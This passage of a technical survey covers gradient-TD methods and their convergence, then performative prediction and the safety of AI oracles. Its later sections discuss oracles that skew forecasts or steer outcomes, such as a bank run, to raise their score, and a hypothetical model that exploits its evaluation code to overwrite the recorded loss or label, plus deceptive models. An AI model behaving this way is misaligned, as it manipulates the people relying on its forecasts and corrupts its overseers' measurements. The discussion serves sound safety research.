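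The direction of steepest descent is AᵀC⁻¹(b − Aθ), a product of three averages. A single transition can't estimate it without bias, for the same reason that a single transition can't give the residual gradient. Sutton, Maei and colleagues solved this in 2009 with a second parameter vector, y, that learns C⁻¹(b − Aθ) from the data. This is less exotic than it looks, because C⁻¹(b − Aθ) is simply the best linear prediction of the TD error from the features. Each transition leads to these calculations:

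1. Compute the TD error δ as usual.
2. Compute the current guess of that error, φᵀy.
3. Move y so that its guess gets closer to δ.
4. Move θ, using the guess in place of an independent second sample.

GTD2 and TDC differ only in the last step:

```
delta = r + gamma * dot(phi_next, theta) - dot(phi, theta)
guess = dot(phi, y)
y = y + beta * (delta - guess) * phi

# GTD2
theta = theta + alpha * guess * (phi - gamma * phi_next)
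# TDC, used instead of the GTD2 line
theta = theta + alpha * (delta * phi - gamma * guess * phi_next)
```

With off-policy data, the terms from the sampled action are also multiplied by the ratio of its probability under the target policy to that under the behaviour policy. TDC is ordinary TD plus a correction for the target's dependence on θ, and the two directions agree on average once y is accurate. For neural networks, y becomes a second learned function. *On Adaptive Step Sizes for Eligibility Traces in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this function's ideal output as the expected TD error in each state.

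Both methods restore the term in φ′ that the stop-gradient removes. Anyone who added the stop-gradient for a reason other than accuracy would have to reconsider that reason before switching.

On the test problem, GTD2 and TDC reliably converge to −1.02r, the fixed point that TD diverges from, but this estimate has the wrong sign.

The drawback is slower learning. Each method has two step sizes, and θ can't move usefully until y roughly estimates the errors. Even with a perfect y, the descent can be slow. With one parameter per state, the projected and ordinary Bellman errors coincide, so GTD2 is slow for the same reason as the residual gradient, which corrected a shared error ten times more slowly than TD in the three-state cycle.

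Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Induced Mirror-Prox Temporal-Difference Learning for Faster Off-Policy Prediction*, compared such methods on four standard problems. They tuned the step sizes separately for each method and ran each one 100 times. The table gives the root-mean-square value error, averaged over the second half of training:

| Method | Two-state | Baird | Random walk | Boyan chain |
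|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD | 33.7 | 28.8 | 0.034 | 0.168 |
| GTD2 | 0.048 | 1.89 | 0.112 | 0.400 |
| TDC | 0.069 | 2.13 | 0.103 | 0.930 |
| TDRC | 17.4 | 5.67 | 0.034 | 0.167 |
| STHTD-MP | 0.000 | 1.95 | 0.040 | 0.169 |

On the two counterexamples, TD fails and the gradient methods do far better. On the random walk and the Boyan chain, where the behaviour policy differs only slightly from the target policy, TD is stable. GTD2 and TDC have about 2.4 to 5.5 times TD's error there, mostly because they haven't finished learning. By the last step on the Boyan chain, GTD2's error was 0.173, nearly as low as TD's.

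*Gradient Temporal-Difference Learning with Regularized Corrections* (2020) introduced TDRC, which is TDC with a single step size and a penalty on y. The penalty shrinks the correction, so TDRC falls between TDC and TD. It matches TD on the easy problems but fails on the two-state problem, which looks odd for a method in this family. The matrices that Chen and colleagues report match the w and 2w problem with equal sampling, γ = 0.9 and no termination. In that setting, once y has converged for the current w, the expected change in w per unit of step size is +0.2w under TD, −0.016w under TDC, and +0.046w under TDRC with the recommended penalty of 1. TDRC's correction is therefore too weak to stop the estimate from growing, though it grows more slowly than under TD. The penalty would have to be below 0.2 for TDRC to converge on this problem.

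Chen and colleagues propose STHTD-MP, which replaces C in the loss formula with a matrix that also uses the behaviour policy's transitions, and takes a trial step before each real one. It needs only one step size but roughly twice the computation per step. It does well on every problem except Baird's, where the matrices are singular and the theory behind the method doesn't apply.

### Recent true-gradient methods

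If A has no inverse, the projected Bellman error has many minimizers, and the usual convergence proofs for GTD2 don't apply. Na and Lee (2026), in *R-GTD*, deal with this case by minimizing a weighted sum,

(c/2) × (mean squared projected Bellman error) + (1/2) × (mean squared estimate)

The second term makes the minimizer unique, and Na and Lee prove that their algorithm converges to it whether or not A is invertible. They tested the algorithm on a problem where the smallest singular value was around 10⁻¹³, with c set to 0.2, 0.4 and 1. Over 30 runs, it converged more stably than two earlier regularized methods.

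When A does have an inverse, R-GTD's answer differs from the TD fixed point by an amount that shrinks like 1/c. Na and Lee conclude that the method doesn't degrade performance in that case. This is true for large c, but the values of c in their main experiment aren't large. On the test problem, R-GTD settles at −0.98r/(0.96 + 1/c), which is −0.50r for c = 1 and −0.16r for c = 0.2. Both answers are at most half the size of the TD fixed point. They are closer to the true value here, but only because the fixed point was so far from it.

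For years the main objection to gradient-TD was that it didn't work well at scale. DQN, SAC and PPO, the algorithms behind much of deep reinforcement learning, all use semi-gradients. In *Gradient Iterated Temporal-Difference Learning*, Vincent, Gerhardt and colleagues (2026) report the first gradient-TD method that learns about as fast as semi-gradient methods on Atari games. The method trains a chain of value functions in parallel, each toward targets computed from the one before, and differentiates through those targets too. That speed removes one practical reason to avoid gradient-TD, but it doesn't show that the final estimates are better.

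New evidence also supports differentiating the Bellman error directly. *Full-Gradient Successor Feature Learning for Multi-Task Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies this to successor features, which are predictions of discounted future features that an agent can reuse when the rewards change. In a grid world called Four Rooms, the full-gradient agent's average return across tasks after training was 3.38, which was 8.2 times that of its semi-gradient counterpart. It also had the highest return in all five domains. The time per step was about the same. In two domains with random slips, a version with averaging beat the semi-gradient agent by 32 to 64 percent in the final evaluation.

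These results contrast with those from Yin and colleagues' grid world, where the residual gradient often learned a bad policy and TD never did. They don't overturn the earlier finding, because they come from three random seeds per domain and the tasks differ. But they suggest that the choice of method depends more on the task than the older literature implies.

### Comparing the remedies

The last column gives the estimated value of the test problem's first state, whose true value is r. In the on-policy sampling row, the second state ends the episode with probability 0.1 at each step, and the learner updates each state as often as the policy visits it.

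| Remedy | Can it change whether learning converges? | Does it change where? | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain TD) | – | – | Diverges |
| Target network | Yes, for better or worse | No | Diverges more slowly |
| Weight penalty, η = 1.2 | Yes | Yes | 4.5r |
| Residual gradient | Yes | Usually | −1.02r |
| GTD2 or TDC | Yes | No | −1.02r |
| R-GTD, c = 1 | Yes | Yes | −0.50r |
| On-policy sampling | Yes | Yes | 0.30r |

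Every remedy that stabilizes learning on the original data gives a poor estimate, because the learner never sees what follows the second state. Better data help more than any of the algorithms, so changing which states are sampled in training is the first thing to try if the designer can do it. If not, GTD2 and TDC are the natural choice when the TD fixed point is known to be good and the only problem is instability. A regularization penalty is easier to add, but someone then has to check the new fixed point.

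### What the proofs cover for neural networks

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) lists the lack of global convergence guarantees outside tabular settings as a weakness of reinforcement learning. This is still mostly true for neural networks, although several theorems now cover special cases.

The oldest group concerns extremely wide networks whose weights barely move from their random starting values. Such a network is almost linear in its parameters, so versions of the linear theory apply. But its hidden layers don't learn features, and feature learning is much of the reason for using a neural network.

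The theorem by Settai and colleagues, from October 2026, allows features to change. It treats a two-layer network of infinite width as a probability distribution over hidden units. Training adds random noise of strength τ and a penalty of (λ/2)‖θ‖² on each unit's parameters. With the target frozen, this distribution relaxes toward a unique best fit at a rate of at least ρτ, where ρ depends on the loss and the penalty. The constant L_p measures how strongly a change in the network affects its own targets. If

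ρτ > L_p

then the distribution converges exponentially to a unique fixed point. Settai and colleagues extend the result to soft Q-learning, an off-policy method that rewards randomness in the policy.

Because of the noise and the penalty, the fixed point isn't the true value function V, even if the network could represent V exactly. In that case, with on-policy data, the root-mean-square error is at most

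√(τ · KL / (1 − γ))

where KL measures how far a distribution that represents V lies from the one that noise and penalty alone would produce.

One would like to have both results at once, convergence and a small bias, but the conditions conflict:

1. The relaxation rate ρτ can't exceed λ, so convergence requires λ > L_p.
2. If a unit's output changes by at most M per unit of change in its parameters, the same M for every input, then Settai and colleagues' formula gives L_p = γM².
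3. Moving the distribution a distance W away from the noise-and-penalty one costs at least λW²/2 in τ · KL, and changes the predictions by at most MW.

For tanh units, whose predictions average to zero under noise and penalty alone, these steps imply that the bias bound is always more than √(γ/(2(1 − γ))) times the root-mean-square size of V. This factor is 1 at γ = 2/3 and about 7 at γ = 0.99. When it exceeds 1, even a network that predicts zero everywhere satisfies the bound. The actual bias may be much smaller, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the converged estimates are accurate at ordinary discount factors.

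It also assumes infinite width, continuous time and exact expected updates. Settai and colleagues ran an experiment with fixed policies on two small Atari-like games. In Asterix, the unregularized loss fell and then rose again, and regularization suppressed the rise. In Breakout, plain TD was already stable, and regularization helped less. Most of the benefit came from the penalty, and the noise added only modestly to it. They didn't estimate ρ or L_p, so the experiment doesn't test the condition.

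Van der Werf and colleagues, in September 2026, gave the most general condition for periodic refreshes. Suppose that with the target frozen, one expected update brings any two parameter vectors closer by a factor q < 1, and that changing the target parameters by one unit changes the update by at most L_θ. Learning without noise then converges if

L_θ < 1 − q

for every K, and to the same fixed point. With independent random samples, a slightly stricter condition ensures that the parameters approach a region around the fixed point. In the paper's bound, the size of that region shrinks like √α and doesn't depend on K. The update needn't be a gradient of anything, so in principle the framework covers the ad hoc modifications that practitioners make.

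Ordinary networks don't meet Van der Werf and colleagues' condition, and the paper doesn't claim that arbitrary networks do. An update that brings all pairs of parameter vectors closer together can have only one resting point. But swapping two hidden units in the same layer, along with their connections, gives a different parameter vector that computes the same function. If one is a resting point, so is the other. The condition can therefore hold only if all the units in a layer end up identical, making the extra units redundant. The strong convexity that Asadi and colleagues assume fails for the same reason, except for special architectures. The mean-field theorem avoids the problem because swapping two units doesn't change the distribution over units.

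A condition of this type can still hold near a particular solution, and one can test for this in a trained network. To do so, one can perturb the frozen copy slightly and run the inner loop twice on the same data, once from the original copy and once from the perturbed one. The difference between the two results' predictions, scaled back down, becomes the next perturbation. Repeating this for several rounds finds the direction that grows fastest. If the difference grows by a factor of more than 1 per refresh, the current solution is unstable under that schedule. A factor below 1 indicates stability only near that solution, for the current policy and data, but the test covers the network, the optimizer and the refresh schedule together.

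## When a prediction affects its own outcome: which influences a stop-gradient leaves out

In TD learning, the stop-gradient blocks an influence that passes through the learner's own estimates, but the safety proposal needs it to block one that passes through the world. Forecasting is a simple case of influence through the world, because a published forecast can change what people do and therefore whether it comes true. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic et al., 2020) calls such predictions performative and gives the example of a bank that rates a loan applicant as likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

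### Stable and optimal predictions

Let D(θ) be the distribution of data that results when people act on a model with parameters θ, and let ℓ(z; w) be the loss of a model with parameters w on data point z. Perdomo and colleagues work with the average loss of one model on the data that another model brings about:

DPR(θ, w) = E[ℓ(z; w)], with z drawn from D(θ)

This gives two different standards for a good model:

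- θ is performatively stable if w = θ minimizes DPR(θ, w) over w. The model is the best one for the outcomes it brings about, with those outcomes held fixed.
- θ is performatively optimal if it minimizes DPR(θ, θ). Here the model's effect on the outcomes counts too.

The function H for TD had the same two-argument form.

A biased coin illustrates the difference between the stable and optimal models. A feature x is either +1 or −1, the model forecasts heads with probability ½ + θx, and the coin lands heads with probability ½ + μx + εθx, so ε measures how strongly the forecast influences the coin. Under squared error, the stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal model has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). With μ = ε = 0.2 and x = 1, the stable model forecasts a 75 percent chance of heads, and the coin lands heads 75 percent of the time. The optimal model forecasts 83 percent, and the coin lands heads 77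 percent of the time. The optimal model overstates the chance of heads, but its average squared error is lower, 0.183 against 0.188, because the overstatement makes the coin easier to predict.

The usual response to shifting data is to retrain on the new data, deploy the new model and repeat. A stable model is one that this procedure leaves unchanged. To say when retraining gets there, let m be the least curvature of the loss in the parameters, and let L be the most that the loss gradient changes per unit of change in the parameters or the data. Let ε now be the most that the data distribution shifts per unit of change in the parameters, measured by how far one would have to move the probability mass. Each retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εL/m, so retraining converges to a unique stable model if

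ε < m/L

If we treat εL as the target force and m as the optimization force, this is the condition F_θ < F_w that Asadi and colleagues later proved for target networks. Perdomo and colleagues also show that, under similar assumptions, all stable and optimal models lie within a distance proportional to ε/m of each other.

If nothing limits how abruptly the world reacts to a forecast, there may be no stable model. Suppose the outcome is 0 whenever the forecast is at least ½, and 1 otherwise. No forecast then matches the outcome it produces, and retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever.

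### Why stable forecasts are honest

In the AI safety literature, an "oracle" is a system that only answers questions. Suppose an oracle reports a probability p for some event, and let f(p) be the event's actual probability after people react to the report. If f(p) = p, the report is still accurate after they react, and p is a fixed point of f.

A scoring rule rewards a forecaster based on the report and the outcome. S(p, q) is the expected score for reporting probability p when the event's true probability is q. The rule is strictly proper if, for every q, S(p, q) is highest only at p = q. One such rule is the quadratic score, which is twice the probability given to the actual outcome, minus the sum p² + (1 − p)². Another is the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, which ordinary language-model pretraining maximizes. These rules reward honesty as long as the report doesn't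 affect q.

Stability restores that reward when the report does affect q. A report p* is performatively stable if p = p* maximizes S(p, f(p*)) over p. Because f(p*) is fixed here and S is strictly proper, the only maximizer is p = f(p*). So p* is stable exactly when p* = f(p*).

For an oracle that can report any probability, each round of retraining replaces p with f(p). Repeated retraining converges from any starting point if f always shrinks the distance between two reports by at least some fixed proportion. It converges to a fixed point from nearby starting points if the slope of f at that point is between −1 and 1.

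### The stop-gradient objective

In their 2023 post *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, Treutlein and Hudson consider an oracle that matches its report to its beliefs without accounting for how the report changes them. The oracle's objective is S(p, f(p)) with a stop-gradient on f(p).

To differentiate it, they use a standard result: every strictly proper rule for a yes-or-no question can be written as

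S(p, q) = G(p) + G′(p)(q − p)

for some strictly convex function G. The right-hand side is the height at q of the line that touches G at p. Such a line lies below the curve everywhere else, which is why no report beats p = q. For the quadratic score, G(p) = p² + (1 − p)². The two gradients are then

- with the stop-gradient: G″(p)(f(p) − p)
- without it: G″(p)(f(p) − p) + G′(p)f′(p)

The shared term moves the report toward the outcome probability that the report causes. The stop-gradient leaves out the extra term, which is the gain in score from changing the outcome.

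Near a fixed point p*, a small step with the stop-gradient multiplies the error by 1 − αG″(p*)(1 − f′(p*)). If G″(p*) is positive, reports that start nearby converge for small enough α whenever f′(p*) is below 1. This requirement is weaker than the one for retraining because it allows steeply negative slopes. Traffic forecasts can have such slopes, since drivers avoid roads that are forecast to be busy. Suppose f has slope −1.5 near a fixed point at 50 percent. Retraining turns a report of 52 percent into 47, then 54.5, then 43, moving further from the fixed point each time. Gradient steps on the quadratic score converge for any α below 0.2. Similarly, in the TD example with estimates w and −2w, plain TD converged, but a long freeze between target refreshes made it overshoot. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023)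 extends the convergence result to questions with many outcomes, under a stricter condition that also limits negative slopes.

Treutlein and Hudson also describe the setup as a game between two parts of an oracle. One part chooses the report p to maximize S(p, q), taking the belief q as given. The other chooses q to match f(p), taking p as given. In a Nash equilibrium, p = q = f(p), so the equilibria are exactly the fixed points. If the reporting part moves first and accounts for how the belief will adapt, it maximizes S(p, f(p)) instead. The driver in the game of chicken gained in the same way from an opponent who could read the driver's strategy.

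Their result on online training matters most to a reviewer, because in that setting nobody has to write `stop_gradient`. The oracle reports p, the world produces an outcome y, and the code takes a gradient step on S(p, y). The outcome arrives as data, so the code differentiates only the report. Averaged over outcomes, the step is

f(p) ∇S(p, 1) + (1 − f(p)) ∇S(p, 0)

which is the stop-gradient update. Ordinary supervised training on live outcomes is therefore already a semi-gradient method, and a search of the code for stop-gradient calls would miss it. (Learning rules that estimate how the average score varies with the report, such as policy gradients, put the missing term back.)

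Several other schemes also lead to a fixed point or close to one. Stuart Armstrong proposed a "backwards-facing" oracle, which trains on the average of all its past losses, and Treutlein and Hudson prove that if its reports converge, they converge to a fixed point. They also consider prediction markets, where the outcome depends on a weighted average of the traders' reports. Under the quadratic score, a trader with weight k has an incentive to misreport by k(p − ½)f′, where f′ is the slope of f at the market's forecast. If the slope is no more than 1, a trader with 1 percent of the weight would be off by at most half a percentage point. A market of many small traders therefore ends up close to a fixed point, even though every trader is maximizing the full score.

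### A forecast that can cause a bank run

Oesterheld and colleagues give an example in which it matters a great deal which fixed point the oracle reaches. A newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and depositors read the forecast before deciding whether to withdraw their money. The probability of a run is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

There are three fixed points:

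| Forecast | Slope of f | Training from nearby | Expected quadratic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4 | Converges to it | 0.82 |
| 60% | 1.225 | Moves away from it | 0.52 |
| 90% | 0.64 | Converges to it | 0.82 |

Training moves the forecast to 10 percent if it starts below 60 percent and to 90 percent if it starts above. A first forecast of 55 percent falls below 11 percent after 14 retrainings. A first forecast of 65 percent gives the bank a 66 percent chance of a run, and training then raises both the forecast and the chance of a run to 90 percent. The forecaster has made a run much more likely, although no update contained a term that rewarded this.

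The starting point usually comes from historical data. A model pretrained on data from decades with few bank runs would start low and settle at 10 percent, while one that starts training in the middle of a panic might not. Chance can also matter, because real training uses individual outcomes rather than f(p). Suppose each outcome moves the forecast a tenth of the way toward 0 or 100 percent. From 55 percent, two bank runs in a row would carry it past 60 percent, to almost 64, and that happens about a third of the time. From 10 percent, it would take eight in a row to pass 60 percent.

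An oracle that maximizes the full score reports 100 percent, which makes the actual probability of a run 94.6 percent. Its expected score is then 0.892, higher than at any fixed point. The only other local maximum is at a report near 3 percent, where the actual probability is about 8 percent and the score is 0.844. The two gradients can also point in opposite directions. From a report of 55 percent, small steps up the full gradient lead to 100 percent, while the stop-gradient update leads to 10 percent.

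### Why score-maximizers exaggerate

For the quadratic score, setting the full gradient to zero gives

p − f(p) = (p − ½) f′(p)

If the best report lies strictly between 0 and 1, it is inaccurate unless it is 50 percent or the slope of f at that report is zero. When f slopes upward, the oracle skews its report away from 50 percent, because an event with a probability closer to 0 or 1 is easier to predict.

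This happens even when the forecast has little influence. Let f(p) = 0.8 + 0.2(p − 0.8), so raising the report by ten points raises the outcome probability by only two. The only fixed point is 80 percent. A score-maximizer reports 90 percent, and the event then happens 82 percent of the time.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this problem arises for every strictly proper rule. For any such rule and any forecast strictly between 0 and 1, they construct an f whose only fixed point is that forecast, even though some other report scores higher. The construction starts with a world in which every forecast is self-fulfilling, so that f(p) = p. Some forecasts then score strictly better than the chosen one, and they still do if f pulls very slightly back toward it. They also show that such cases are typical. If a smooth f is drawn at random, under mild conditions on the distribution, the probability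 that an optimal report in the interior is also a fixed point is zero.

If the slope of f is never steeper than L in either direction, the quadratic score keeps the report's error within L/2. If L is below 1, the report also lies within L/(2(1 − L)) of the fixed point. In simulations with straight-line f, both bounds were tight for slopes up to 0.5, where the worst error is 25 percentage points. Above 0.5, the score becomes a convex function of the report, so the oracle always reports 0 or 100 percent. The worst error then shrinks as the slope approaches 1, but only because the report increasingly determines the outcome.

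Oesterheld and colleagues drew 1,000 random linear functions with five outcomes and got results for 948. The average distance between the reported and the actual distribution was 0.10, and a quarter of the reports were off by more than 0.138. These are toy functions, so the results are only weak evidence of how much a deployed forecaster would distort its reports.

With two outcomes, a better scoring rule can in principle make this error as small as we like. The general form of the equation above is p − f(p) = f′(p)G′(p)/G″(p). If G′(p) = e^(Kp), then G′(p)/G″(p) = 1/K, so the error shrinks as K grows. To guarantee an error of at most one percentage point for slopes up to 0.5, K has to be 50, and the rule then penalizes the same small mistake about 4,000 times as heavily at 67 percent as at 50 percent. Training with this rule would give a model almost no incentive to be accurate around 50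 percent. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with such a guarantee has an imbalance of this kind, which grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can give an arbitrarily good guarantee.

Even if a rule forced accurate reports, the oracle would still prefer some fixed points to others. An accurate report scores G(p), which is convex, so the oracle never prefers a fixed point that lies between two others. In the bank example, the exponential rule above favours 90 percent over 10 percent.

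### How this compares with TD

TD fits the framework of Perdomo and colleagues if we count bootstrapped targets as data. D(θ) is then the distribution of states paired with targets computed from θ. Retraining corresponds to fitted value iteration, and the performatively stable parameters of a linear learner are its TD fixed point. The two schemes have the same mathematical structure, but they block different things:

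| | TD learning | Forecaster trained on live outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Treated as fixed | Estimated value of the next state | Probability of the outcome |
| Blocked route runs through | The learner's parameters | People who react to the forecast |
| To get the full gradient | Delete the stop-gradient | Estimate how people react |
| At the resting point | Estimates agree with each other, as far as the features allow | Forecast agrees with the world |

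The last row shows an advantage the forecaster has over TD. A fixed-point forecast is correct about the world, whereas TD can fit one estimate to another that is wrong. But this holds only if the forecaster can answer each question separately. If it has the same inputs for two banks, and their chances of a run are 20 and 60 percent whatever it reports, the stable forecast is 40 percent for both.

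TD with a separate parameter for each state has only one fixed point, because discounting makes the targets change by less than the estimates do. Nothing similar limits how people react to a forecast. In the bank example, a one-point change in a forecast of around 60 percent changes the probability of a run by more than a point, and this strong reaction separates the two stable outcomes.

In *Solving Hidden Monotone Variational Inequalities with Surrogate Losses*, D'Orazio, Vucetic and colleagues (2024) study a broad class of such problems, where the learner repeatedly lowers a loss and then recomputes its target. In ordinary minimization of a smooth loss, the rounds converge if each one closes some fixed share of the gap between its starting loss and the lowest loss it could reach. They construct a two-player problem where every round closes at least half of that gap and the parameters still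 diverge, whatever the step size. A falling loss within each round of retraining therefore doesn't show that the rounds converge.

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, asks what happens when the model's influence is strong. In the simplest version, the average outcome is as + bp, where s is a signal that doesn't depend on the model, such as the quality of a video, p is the model's prediction, and a and b are their weights. Retraining with squared error and a penalty of δp² gives

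p ← (as + bp)/(1 + δ)

This converges to as/(1 + δ − b) from every starting point if |b| < 1 + δ. With a = 1 and b = 1.98, it has the same resting points as the earlier TD test problem, where a penalty stabilized learning but changed the answer.

Hardt's conclusion is more optimistic than that example suggests, because many systems only have to rank items. If b is the same for every item and the penalty is large enough, the limit is a positive multiple of s, so the items end up in the right order. After two retrainings, one can also calculate the original stable point from b, which equals the ratio of two successive changes in the model, multiplied by 1 + δ.

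The penalty is harder to use with an oracle that reports probabilities, because it can distort the report. With δ = 1, the oracle would report 25 percent for an event that has a 50 percent chance whatever it reports. Oesterheld and colleagues reject regularized scoring rules because such rules no longer reward honest forecasts, even when the forecast has no influence on the outcome.

Hardt's linear model has at most one stable point unless b = 1, so if retraining converges from every start, the initial model's effect eventually disappears. The same holds for language models that train partly on their predecessors' output. If a constant share λ of each training set comes from the previous model and the rest is real text, the gap between the model and the real text shrinks by a factor of λ per round, assuming unlimited data and perfect fitting. The starting point matters permanently only if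 λ = 1. If developers instead keep all the old generated data and add the same amounts each round, the gap still closes, but much more slowly. The bank run doesn't behave this way because its response to the forecast is nonlinear.

### Is such a forecaster safer?

Treutlein and Hudson prefer an oracle with a stop-gradient for two reasons. Its reports are honest, which gives people better information to act on. It also doesn't optimize over fixed points, so it can't choose among them to pursue a goal of its own. The fixed point it reaches depends instead on where training started and how the search works.

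The case for honesty is strong but limited. In the bank example, the score-maximizer is wrong by more than five points, while the stop-gradient forecaster is exactly right. Treutlein and Hudson add that honesty would let us restrict an oracle to cases with a single, safe fixed point. That requires knowing f well enough to count its fixed points, but Oesterheld and colleagues assume that the person asking the question doesn't know f.

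The argument about optimization is weaker, because a forecaster that doesn't choose its fixed point can still land on a terrible one. If the first forecast for the bank were equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 percent, training would end 40 percent of the time at the fixed point where a run is 90 percent likely. Armstrong has made the general point that self-confirming predictions can be very bad. The condition f(p) = p requires only that the report match the outcome, however bad, so a forecast of war that provokes the war satisfies it. The stop-gradient removes a systematic push toward outcomes that are easy to predict, which is useful, but much less so than a push toward good outcomes would be.

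Treutlein and Hudson warn that an oracle with a stop-gradient may still optimize outcomes to find a fixed point, with possibly bad consequences. They think the safest oracles would predict only things they can't influence. They also note that a trained model might optimize a different objective on new questions, even if training set the right incentives.

The last of these caveats is hard to dismiss, because historical training data fit both kinds of oracle. On such data f is constant, so its slope is zero and the two gradients are identical. Treutlein and Hudson suggest that a model trained on historical data may learn to match its reports to its beliefs and never learn to steer, since steering gains nothing when the outcomes are already settled. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) raises the opposite possibility, that the model could start steering once someone deploys it where it knows it can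 affect the outcome. As a remedy, the paper proposes making predictors compete in a zero-sum game, where a predictor gains nothing by making the world easier to predict if its rival benefits equally.

*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) provides some direct evidence that people respond to AI predictions in a way that makes f slope upward. In each of five rounds, participants chose between taking one box and taking two, then learned what an AI had predicted. When the AI always predicted two boxes, its accuracy rose because participants changed their behaviour, but when it always predicted one box, its accuracy stayed about the same. An arbitrary prediction became more accurate without any improvement in the AI, so rising accuracy on live outcomes isn't proof that a forecaster has learned something about the world. The difference between the two conditions also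 suggests that f may have to be measured separately for each kind of forecast.

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, accepts that forecasts influence people, since that is why anyone asks for them, and tries to remove the oracle's choice among self-consistent answers. Some researchers propose asking the oracle a counterfactual question instead, such as how likely the event would be if nobody read the answer. Heitzig objects that somebody will read the answer, so it describes a situation that won't occur.

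He proposes instead that the oracle report a set of probabilities under a rule fixed in advance. The set must contain exactly the probabilities that could result if readers narrowed it down in any way and acted on what remained, and the oracle reports the smallest such set. If the oracle may report only intervals, and readers' reactions satisfy a monotonicity assumption, the reported interval runs from the probability of the event when the oracle gives no information to the fixed point that repeated retraining would reach from there. If the bank's chance of a run without any forecast were 30 percent, the oracle would report 10 to 30 percent.

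This takes the decision away from the oracle, but the answer still depends on a starting point. A baseline of 59 percent gives an interval of 10 to 59, and a baseline of 61 percent gives 61 to 90. The baseline has the advantage of being a fact about the world that people can try to check, whereas a trained forecaster's starting point may be an accident of its network's initialization. Heitzig also offers a more neutral version, which has to include every self-consistent forecast. For the bank, that interval would cover at least 10 to 90 percent, which is accurate but wouldn't help a depositor decide what to do.

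## Checking for routes by which the omitted influence returns

Even when an update's gradient omits an influence, another part of the training setup can reintroduce it. Besides reading the loss function, a reviewer therefore has to check how the team chooses among runs, how the code estimates gradients, who reads the outputs, and what goals the trained model has learned.

### Why a supervised learner shouldn't manipulate its data

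Suppose a network answers one question a day, and a slightly worse answer today would make tomorrow's question much easier. In *Partial Agency*, Demski argued that gradient training won't teach the network to manipulate tomorrow's question this way. Today's update depends only on today's answer, so it weakens the weights that made that answer worse. Tomorrow's update strengthens the weights that answer the easier question correctly, which may not be the weights that made it easier. Other parts of the network can benefit from the manipulation without being penalized for the worse answer, and they gradually take over. Manipulation can survive if the same weights happen to do both jobs, but Demski considered this fragile because every other part that can answer the easier question also receives some of the reinforcement.

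Wei Dai objected with a case that doesn't involve later questions. Training might produce a model that searches for ways to lower the recorded loss, meaning the number stored in a certain place in the computer's memory. Such a model would answer well on almost any set of questions. But once it understood its own computer, it could output a string that exploits a flaw in the code reading its answers, and then overwrite the loss or the correct label. It would be perfectly myopic, since it gains on the present question, but it would be changing the world to fit its answer.

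Hubinger replied that this would be very surprising, because training tends to produce goals that are simple and easy to state in terms of the model's inputs. Evolution gave animals an aversion to pain rather than a wish to spread their DNA, and caring about a memory cell is more like wanting to spread DNA. Dai answered that a simple goal would score worse if the training data were diverse enough, so enough training should eventually favor a goal like caring about the memory cell, though a deceptive model might well appear first. Demski agreed with Dai that the notions differ, and that myopia may be the weaker condition.

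Rohin Shah proposed instead that learners ignore such influences because learning algorithms treat their data points as independent samples. In supervised learning, a data point is one question with its answer, so the algorithm has no way to represent an effect of the first answer on the second question. Demski accepted this at first but retracted it in *IID vs Myopia*. Manipulation has nothing to gain if questions are independent, whereas a myopic learner gets no credit for manipulation even if there is plenty to gain.

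Demski's counterexample was Solomonoff induction, an idealized method that weights every computable hypothesis by how well it has predicted so far. It doesn't assume independence, but it still doesn't favor manipulative hypotheses. Suppose a manipulative hypothesis has 1,000 times the weight of a rival and gives up some accuracy to keep the world predictable. The rival benefits from the same predictability without losing accuracy. If the manipulative hypothesis gives each actual outcome 10 percent less probability than the rival does, it loses its lead after 66 predictions and can no longer control the output. Shah replied that independence was only meant as an especially clean case.

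The distinction matters in a review because the two protections fail in different ways. A forecaster trained on historical data is protected because the outcomes don't depend on its forecasts, which stops being true when people start acting on the forecasts. A forecaster trained on live outcomes is protected by how training assigns credit, so anything that changes the credit assignment can remove the protection.

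### Selection among whole runs

An outer loop is any procedure, such as a hyperparameter search, that compares training runs and keeps the better ones. Anything that improves a run's score makes the run more likely to be kept, including easier data that the run itself created. Treutlein and Hudson note that a search scoring each algorithm by its accumulated loss would favour algorithms that optimize the full effect of their predictions, without a stop-gradient.

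In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this with two deliberately tiny tasks. They call an incentive "hidden" if the learner wouldn't pick up the behaviour it encourages even with unlimited capacity and training, and they looked for changes to the algorithm that reveal such incentives.

In the supervised task, the learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best predictions are both zero. But predicting more than 0.5 for the second number removes all the randomness from the first number at the next step. If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, predicting zero for both gives an expected squared error of 2 per step, while holding the second prediction just above 0.5 gives about 1.25. The gradient reflects only the extra 0.25 of error on the second number, so it always pushes that prediction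 back toward zero.

The reinforcement-learning task is a prisoner's dilemma that the agent plays against its own previous action, which it can't observe:

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperate | ½ | 0 |

Defecting increases the current reward by ½, while cooperating increases the next reward by 1. An agent that always cooperates gets 0 per step, and one that always defects gets −½. Since γ = 0, the agent is supposed to ignore the next reward and defect.

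The outer loop was population-based training (PBT), which trains many learners in parallel. Every T steps, PBT replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. The basic learners almost never picked up the hidden strategy in either task without PBT. Adding PBT left the loss and the rewards unchanged, but the learners then often picked up the strategy, especially when the population was large and T was small.

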